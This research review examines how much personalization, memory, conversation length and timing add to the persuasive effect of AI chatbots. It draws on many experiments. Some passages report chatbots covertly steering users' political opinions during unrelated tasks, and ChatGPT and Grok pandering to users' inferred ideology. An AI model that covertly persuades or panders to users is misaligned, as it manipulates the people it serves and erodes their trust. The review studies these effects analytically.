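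In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well a model and professional canvassers raised money. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant talked with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with a model about an unrelated topic. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

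Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so a model can evidently raise money while relying on information. But these facts were about the results of acting, not the seriousness of the problem. The experiment didn't test a slowed-down version of Claude or another prompt, so it doesn't show whether the facts made the difference. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for helping them plan how to act.

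About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the conversations with Claude nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

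## Does the conversation itself tell the model enough about the person?

In the political conversations, personal data added 0.43 percentage points over generic models. The generic models could already fit their arguments to what people wrote over a typical seven turns, so the total benefit of fitting arguments to people could be much larger.

Suppose half of the people who oppose net zero worry about their bills and half about power cuts. An argument about insulation grants moves the first group by 6 points and the second by 2, and an argument about battery storage does the reverse. A written message that gives everyone the same argument moves people by 4 points on average. If a conversation reveals each person's worry, the model can choose the matching argument and move everyone by 6. Now suppose personal data lets the model refine its argument, for example by telling renters about grants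 for tenants, and this raises the average to 6.5. An experiment that compares conversations with and without the data will measure a gain of 0.5 points, although fitting the argument to the person adds 2.5 points in total.

### Conversations and written messages

A written message can't adapt to its reader, so comparing one with a conversation gives some idea of what the usual experiments miss. In two of their three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and its conversations by 2.94 pp more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and its conversations by 3.60 pp more. The GPT-4.5 comparison excludes conversations in which a reward model chose the replies, because the messages weren't chosen that way.

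A short message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A model can have gained at most the remaining 3 to 3.6 points by learning about people as they talked, unless some other feature of conversation made it less persuasive than a message. That maximum is still roughly seven or eight times the gain from supplied data.

Conversations also differ from messages in other ways. These lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. There are at least three possible explanations for the advantage of conversation, and they make different predictions:

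- The model fits its replies to the person. The advantage should then shrink if the written message already answers the person's own reasons.
- The model has more time and makes more claims. A written text with the same content should then do about as well.
- People think harder when they have to reply. The advantage should then depend on taking part, and it should last, because opinions tend to be more durable when people have thought about them.

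Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, in experiments large enough to detect a three-point difference. So conversation isn't always more persuasive, and its advantage may depend on how much the model says in each format.

The number of claims may not explain all of the advantage of conversation over a message. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.30 pp per claim across their prompts. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed about ten more claims in conversation than in its message to gain 2.94 pp, and GPT-4.5 would have needed about twelve more for its larger gain. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, although that average includes much weaker models.

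There is better evidence that the amount a model writes matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues later limited a model to roughly human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, even though it could still read and answer everything the person wrote. That drop is larger than the gap between conversations and messages in the earlier study. But writing less also leaves the model less room to address what the person has said, so the limit may have reduced tailoring too.

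The evidence on durability goes against the third explanation. After a month, GPT-4o's conversations had almost no remaining advantage over its message. If replying had made people think harder, more of the advantage should have lasted. These later estimates are imprecise, so a lasting advantage of about a point is still possible.

### When the arguments are the same

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared a chatbot with a written text, using the same arguments for both. In August 2025, he asked Americans whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year. He excluded those who chose the middle of the seven-point scale and tried to move everyone else towards the middle. In one group, 287 people talked with GPT-4o, which was given their starting opinion and a list of arguments for each side. In another, 277 people read the list that Walter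 had given to human persuaders in a third group.

Both the chatbot and the text moved people towards the middle. The text did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Walter had no untreated control group, so some of the movement in each group may be ordinary drift towards the middle, but this should affect the groups about equally. The small sample is a bigger limitation. If opinions varied about as much as in the political studies, a comparison between groups of 280 could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more on a 0 to 100 scale. Walter could therefore have missed an advantage as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

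His result still fits the second explanation best, since the advantage of conversation was no longer detectable once the text contained the same arguments. Readers of a full list can also do some of the tailoring themselves. Someone who worries about wages can skip the paragraph on crime and focus on the one on wages, without anyone having to predict her choice.

People who talked with the chatbot felt more strongly than people who read the text that their individual concerns had been addressed. But this feeling did not predict how much people's opinions changed once Walter controlled for how much they had learned and how much they trusted the source. The analysis is correlational, and people may be poor judges of whether an argument fits them, but it suggests that a conversation can feel more personal without being more persuasive.

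Walter's first experiment, with 811 Americans, supports the same conclusion. One chatbot argued for a middle position on American support for Ukraine, and another discussed the same subject without arguing for a change of view. People enjoyed the second chatbot more and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Yet those who talked with the first ended up 0.39 points closer to the middle of the seven-point scale than those who talked with the second. Discussing a subject with an attentive partner therefore doesn't have the same effect as hearing arguments about it. However, Walter had told the second chatbot to leave people more confident in their existing opinions, which may have widened the gap.

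A much smaller experiment had a different result. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 79% said the subject had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the 14 who read the essay. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the researchers asked people whether they had changed instead of measuring their opinions before and after. In both groups, 29% said they were more likely to act.

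One of the chatbot's conversations shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. The chatbot told a participant that commuters can save over $10,000 a year by using public transport, and asked what they would do with the money. The participant said they would buy a new laptop and phone. This made the argument personal, but the participant supplied the personal detail in reply to a question the chatbot would have asked anyone.

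### When the message already answers the person

If a conversation persuades mainly because it reveals people's reasons, it should have little advantage over a message whose author already knows those reasons. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* nearly tested this, because its single message already answered each person's theory and reasons. A full conversation lowered belief by 2.8 points more than the message did, with an interval from about zero to 5.7.

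Some of that gap may come from people dropping out. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of the conversation group before the final rating, but only 0.8% of the message group. People who leave a conversation early may be the ones it failed to persuade. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the gap fell to 2.2 points.

The gap in points is nearly as large as in the political experiments, which suggests that the conversation had some advantage other than revealing people's reasons. Relative to the message's effect, though, the gap is only about half as large. GPT-4o's political conversations added 48% to the effect of its message, while the conspiracy conversations added 27%. We don't know which comparison is more appropriate, and the two sets of experiments also differ in their models, subjects and participants. Unlike a message written in advance,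 a conversation can also respond to objections that people raise only after hearing the first argument.

The experiments on newly formed conspiracy theories offer a little evidence that fit matters. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, Costello and colleagues measured belief both in the theory each person had described and in the general statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy. The list of facts lowered belief in the general statement by 3.8 points, but belief in people's own theories by only 1.4. Plain facts may make people somewhat less suspicious in general while barely changing their belief in their particular theory. However, the gap was much smaller in the experiment after Charlie Kirk's murder, where the list lowered the two beliefs by 1.5 and 1.0 points, so it may be due to chance.

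### Answering a reply or modelling a person

A model can adapt to a person in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the woman who opposes net zero because of her heating bill writes, "Insulation would cost me more than I'd ever save." The model can answer with the size of the available grants and the usual savings. It needs only her sentence to do this, and the same answer would suit almost anyone who wrote the same thing.

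Alternatively, the model could use her replies to build a detailed profile of her. It might conclude from her phrasing and examples that she is about 60, lives in an old house in the countryside, distrusts the government and worries about her grandchildren. It could then choose an argument about something she has never mentioned. People who fear manipulation by AI often have this second ability in mind, but a model can be very persuasive with only the first.

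The formula from earlier for the gain from knowing people's types can be split to show the difference. Let S be what the person has said so far, and let X be everything about her that affects how she responds. As before, t(m, X) is the effect of argument m on her. Then

value of answering = E[max over m of E[t(m, X) | S]] − max over m of E[t(m, X)]

value of modelling = E[max over m of t(m, X)] − E[max over m of E[t(m, X) | S]]

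E[t(m, X) | S] is the average effect of an argument on all the people who would have said the same thing. The first line is the gain from choosing the best argument for that group instead of using one argument for everybody. The second line is the further gain from knowing which member of the group the person is. In the net zero example, the first gain is 2 points and the second is 0.5, if the model uses the conversation perfectly and the personal data contains everything else that matters. Experiments that supply personal data mainly test the second gain.

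In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska gave three language models posts from ChangeMyView, with no information about the people who wrote them, and asked for one reply to each. They used automatic classifiers to label the social intent of each post and reply, such as sharing knowledge, showing trust or expressing conflict. The models had only the post to work from, but their replies tended to match its intent. GPT-3.5's replies did so even more strongly than the human replies that had changed the poster's mind.

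Some of what looked like attention to the individual was formulaic. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title, whatever the post said. Expressions of trust were among the rarest features of the successful human replies. In 83% of cases, paid readers judged the model's argument more likely than the human one to change the poster's view. But the posters never saw the models' arguments, so this figure measures the readers' impressions rather than whether the arguments persuaded anyone.

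A reward model can also make replies fit better with little information about any individual. The one that Hackenburg and colleagues built chose replies based on what had worked in earlier conversations. It might have learned, for instance, that people who object to the cost of a policy respond better to a specific figure than to a promise of long-term benefits. That rule would come entirely from other people, but it would be useful with a new person as soon as she mentioned cost. The researchers withheld the personal data from the reward model in about half of the conversations. Among the open models, most of the gain from reward modelling didn't depend on that data.

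Good replies are therefore not evidence that a model understands the individual. Researchers could test whether it does by keeping a person's latest message the same and changing the earlier conversation. If the reply stays the same, the model is only answering the latest message. If the reply changes, researchers would still have to show that the change makes it more persuasive to that person.

### What a model can infer from someone's writing

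Language models can infer a lot about people from ordinary text. According to Dönmez and Falenska, Peters and Matz showed in 2024 that models can infer the psychological dispositions of social media users. In the University of Zurich's ChangeMyView experiment, a model guessed people's demographics and politics from their earlier posts.

That experiment also directly tested whether such guesses make a model more persuasive, but it was too small to settle the question. Nobody could check the guesses, so even a clear null result could have meant either that the guesses were wrong or that the attributes don't matter.

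A guess about a person can increase persuasion only if it is accurate, it concerns something that affects which argument works, and the model uses it to choose a better argument. The experiments that gave the model true attributes test the last two conditions. Static messages are the best test, since the model can't learn anything else about the reader. In those experiments, messages tailored to true demographic and political attributes were not detectably more persuasive than a generic message. Guesses about the same attributes are less accurate, so they are unlikely to do better.

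It might be more useful for a model to infer from a person's replies that she is losing interest, has misunderstood a point or is less certain than she claims. No survey question asked beforehand would supply this information. The model could then change the subject or explain the point again. We can learn little about how useful this ability is by giving a model data on age or party.

A model may also infer things about a person without writing them down. Some of the internal values it computes as it processes the conversation could represent the person's likely age or politics. Finding such a representation wouldn't show that it affects persuasion. To test this, researchers would have to change the representation while leaving the text alone, for example by making the model represent a Conservative voter as a Labour one, and then measure whether its replies became less persuasive to that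 voter. If they didn't, the inference would be irrelevant to persuasion, even if it was accurate.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The three explanations for the advantage of conversation could be tested by having some people read a conversation that the model had with somebody else. Psychologists call this a yoked design, because what one participant sees depends on what another did. Everyone would start by stating an opinion and the reasons for it, and the researchers would then assign them at random to one of three groups:

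- People in the first group talk with the model.
- People in the second group read the model's conversation with someone who had the same opinion and the same reasons.
- People in the third group read its conversation with someone who had the same opinion but different reasons.

The researchers would match the conversations for length and number of claims. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern:

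| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Replies fitted to the person | The first two groups move about equally, and the third moves less |
| More time and more claims | All three groups move about equally |
| Having to reply | The first group moves more than the other two, which are about equal |

The explanations may all be partly right, and the differences between the groups would then show how much each contributes. The second group's result minus the third's measures the benefit of fit. The first group's result minus the second's measures the benefit of taking part, plus any closer fit that a live conversation allows.

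No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, although much of the material for one already exists. Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant to explain their view, then collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations and counted the claims in them. Researchers could look for suitable pairs in such an archive if the original participants had consented to strangers reading what they wrote.

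One problem with this design is that readers would see how the original participant reacted, which might influence them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people rated an AI persuader as more persuasive when a second AI agent appeared to accept its arguments than when the second agent resisted them. Neither condition differed significantly from the control condition, so it isn't clear whether acceptance raised the ratings or resistance lowered them. To avoid this problem, researchers could choose conversations in which the original participants had changed their opinions by similar amounts, or remove their reactions and keep only their reasons and objections.

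A conversation tailored to someone else may also persuade less than one tailored to nobody, as falsely personalized messages sometimes do. The difference between the second and third groups would then include both the harm of a bad fit and the benefit of a good one. Adding a fourth group that reads a generic text with the same length and number of claims would separate these two effects.

Reading also takes less effort than talking. A variation could keep the effort the same by having the model write its whole case in advance, in seven parts. Participants would type a response after each part, as in a normal conversation, but their responses wouldn't affect the later parts. Some people would notice and get annoyed, so the researchers would need to present the exchange honestly as a series of messages with space for comments.

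Such an experiment would have to be large. If opinions vary by 17 points, as in the earlier calculation, reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about 4,500 people per group, or 18,000 for the four groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' study had more than four times as many responses.

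## Would richer data or longer acquaintance make personalization matter more?

In most experiments so far, a model and a stranger talked once, for about ten minutes, and the model knew at most a dozen facts about the person. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year may have told it about her job, her debts and her arguments with her sister, and may trust it more than a chatbot she meets in a survey. Giving the model personal data added an average of only 0.43 percentage points to persuasion in the largest political experiments, but personalization might add much more when an assistant has a long memory of the user.

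### Why a long history could be different

Old conversations record how a person has responded to arguments, which her age and party don't show. *MERIT* (2026), a design for a system that sells insurance over many sessions, shows how a model could use such a record. The system stores a summary of each session, an estimate of how close the customer is to committing, and records of how well each strategy worked from turn to turn and how the bargaining went.

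But learning what works on one person is slow. Suppose an assistant tries two strategies on her ten times each, and her opinion varies between conversations for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the assistant couldn't reliably tell a strategy that moves her by 4 points from one that moves her by 6. It would learn faster by combining her record with those of similar people, which only a company with many users can do.

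Familiarity could also make a model more persuasive without improving its arguments. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Relationships with chatbots can develop within weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions used an unfamiliar chatbot for a month, and from the third week their responses to it grew more like those to their own companions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships and capturing attention as forms of persuasion, but a single paid conversation hardly tests either.

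Using more facts about a person to tailor a message has added little where researchers have tried it. In the advertising experiments by Tappin and colleagues, matching on one characteristic worked as well as matching on several, and Hackenburg and Margetts found no reliable gain from adding attributes to a prompt. According to Yazan and colleagues, personalization looked like the most effective strategy when Lin and colleagues compared their election conversations afterwards, but a further experiment that withheld it from some participants found no significant difference.

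Most of these facts overlapped, since a model that knows someone's age, religion and education can already guess a good deal about her politics. Overlap is less likely to explain the equally small gain from using people's own reasons. A long history would help much more only if it contained something more useful for choosing an argument than a person's own account of why she disagrees. It might, because people don't always know their reasons or write them in a survey.

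### Hobbies and heart rates

In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues' assistant drew its analogies from a participant's job, studies or hobbies, which political experiments rarely use. To vary warmth, the researchers also had half of the tailored and half of the untailored assistants add praise and emojis. They measured how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 0-to-100 scale.

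Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive than the plain version, and so did warmth alone. The version with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.285). The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. The true harm from tailoring may therefore well be smaller than 7 points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

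The assistant announced its tailoring with a sentence beginning "Let me explain it based on your background in", which may have made people suspect it was trying to win them over. The analogies lengthened each answer by about 21 words without adding any information about the budget. Neither tailoring nor warmth significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. The researchers didn't tell the assistant whether a participant had approved the budget, so it couldn't tailor its argument to that position in advance.

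A model could also use information that people never put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Participants learned about this only after the first two conversations.

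In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, having the measurements was associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). That equals 9.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, about 22 times the average gain from personal data in the political experiments.

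There is reason to doubt an effect this large from 24 people. The interval runs from 1 to 18 points on the 0 to 100 scale. People also discussed different topics with and without the measurements, which adds noise.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the model received both the measurements and an instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions. An average of 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the other conversations. People may simply have responded to a more assertive style.

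The model did use the measurements. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs that it adapted to emotion in nearly all cases when it had both the measurements and an instruction to use them, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. Nobody checked whether it inferred people's feelings correctly. A study could test whether that matters by giving the model another person's heart rate in some conversations. If opinions moved just as far, the benefit would come from the change of style and not from knowing the person's state.

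### Chatbots that remember

Two large experiments randomized whether a chatbot had a memory of its users, but they focused on how people felt about the chatbot and used it, not on whether it changed their opinions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants whose chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations rated its memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among the others. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 percentage points.

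Kirk and colleagues also varied how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship. Even when the chatbots remembered nothing, the versions that tried to build a relationship seemed 13 percentage points more personalized to users. An assistant can therefore make people feel known without any data about them.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey that typically took 26 minutes, and a third's received neither. With each day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate in all three groups.

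At first, people in the personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no memories to draw on, only the instruction to personalize, so this may have caused much of the gap. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had roughly halved.

After the last session, the researchers tested whether people would accept the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Neither kind of personalization made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

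Memory may have made people share more about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages grew about 60% faster in the memory group than in the group without personalization. An assistant that remembers could therefore collect better data over time, and five days may be too short for any persuasive advantage to appear.

*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations in which each participant discussed one subject, such as climate change or health misinformation, over four weeks. The researchers measured persuasion in every session, so the data could show whether people become easier to persuade as they get used to a chatbot. But the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, which doesn't isolate how much remembering a person adds to persuasion.

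### What ChatGPT tells different voters

Memory already affects the political answers of at least one commercial assistant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory had been on.

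ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without memory, so the researchers used that variation as a baseline. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

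The researchers measured slant in the answers, not changes in users' opinions. The slant favoured views that users already held, so it would tend to reinforce those views, while a persuader usually wants to change them. The analysis is also preliminary. The comparison may understate the total effect of personalization on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even when memory is off.

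ChatGPT can also adjust its answers within one conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok adapted what they told simulated users about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, although the users never stated their ideology. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) warn that a model's picture of its user often follows stereotypes. Messages based on such a picture might persuade less than messages written with no information about the user, as the mismatched messages did.

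### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by an assistant that people knew and used for ordinary tasks. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They asked people who already used AI to have their usual assistant summarize their preferences, and the new chatbot then used that summary. For four weeks, participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

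The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could raise the subject once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when it fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot.
- The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot in the final survey.

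Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm opinion about it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. The table below shows the results, converted from a five-point scale to the usual 0 to 100. The last column shows the change in the share of people who would take the chatbot's side in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month.

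| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Effect on a 0 to 100 scale | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | about 1 pp | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | about 12 pp | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it seldom happened. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even so, 40% of the treated group never encountered basic income during the eight weeks. Many other political subjects would have been harder to raise, since immigration came up in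 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

The messages also had little effect on the people they reached. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that. Assuming that the covert instruction affected nobody else, the effect on the people reached was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51).

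A brief remark in a conversation about something else gives people little reason to change their minds. Covert conversations typically had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Covert instructions on the same platform worked better when the researchers directed people to discuss social media during the first four weeks. A chatbot told to praise social media moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further than one told to be balanced, and a gap of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

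Velez and colleagues didn't randomize personalization, so their experiment can't measure the value of knowing the user. Both the covert and unmodified chatbots could draw on imported preferences, and no participant used a version without them. The open conversation differed from the covert ones in its length, its directness and the chatbot used, so we can't tell from the tenfold gap whether familiarity helps. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among the others, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.38).

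A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, or train it to persuade. But even these restrained remarks made people rate the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 standard deviations on each measure. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Limited exposure may help explain why persuasion by AI is hard to find outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers being persuasive easy compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in studies haven't carried over to the real world. The lack of known cases is weak evidence for this by itself, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

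### Choosing whom to reach, and when

If attention is scarce, personal data may help more in choosing whom to approach than in choosing what to tell them. Choosing whom to approach can help whenever some people are easier to persuade than others, even if the same argument works best on everyone.

Suppose the best argument moves one group by 9 points and another group of the same size by 1 point. A campaign that can afford to reach only half of the people would move those it reaches by 5 points on average if it picked them at random. If it picked only the first group, it would move them by 9 points, 80% more, with the same message.

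In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and signing increased mostly among those who did. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore contact people who already support the petition, while one that wants to change opinions should contact people who don't. Ordinary demographic data may not identify the right people to contact, though, since it didn't reliably predict who changed their minds about conspiracy theories.

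An assistant's records can help predict who is likely to give it openings to persuade them. Velez and colleagues took each person's conversations from the first four weeks, replayed them with the covert instructions added, and counted how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the covert instructions had no larger effect on people with more predicted openings.

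That result doesn't rule out a benefit from reaching people more often. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 standard deviations. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, a difference the experiment was too small to detect reliably. People who often talk about work and money may also have firmer views on basic income, which would hide some of the benefit.

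There is more evidence that timing matters. The table shows the effect of covert persuasion among people who, shortly before giving their final opinion, had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up basic income. The ranges come from two ways of identifying these openings.

| Last opening before the final survey | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Same day | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.10 to 0.12 |
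| Within seven days | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| All participants | 0.034 |

The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, and people who had recently discussed money or work may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the pattern fits the earlier political experiments, in which most of the effect faded within months. So a persuader who reaches a voter on the day she fills in her ballot could have several times the effect of one who reaches her months earlier.

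Data on individuals is useful for timing a message when people decide at different times, for example when they vote early or renew an energy contract. A campaign doesn't need such data to know the date of an election. An assistant has an unusual advantage because a user may tell it that she is about to decide. Such moments are rare in politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

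Reaching the right people also affects what persuasion costs. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Suppose reaching people makes up nearly all of this cost, and personal data doubles the share of those contacted who agree to talk. The cost per persuaded voter would then fall by almost half, even if the conversations were no more persuasive. To save as much through better arguments, a campaign would have to nearly double the effect of each conversation, but giving the model personal data has raised that effect by about 5%.

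No experiment has shown that personal data can double people's response to an AI persuader, although advertising platforms already use such data to choose who sees a message.
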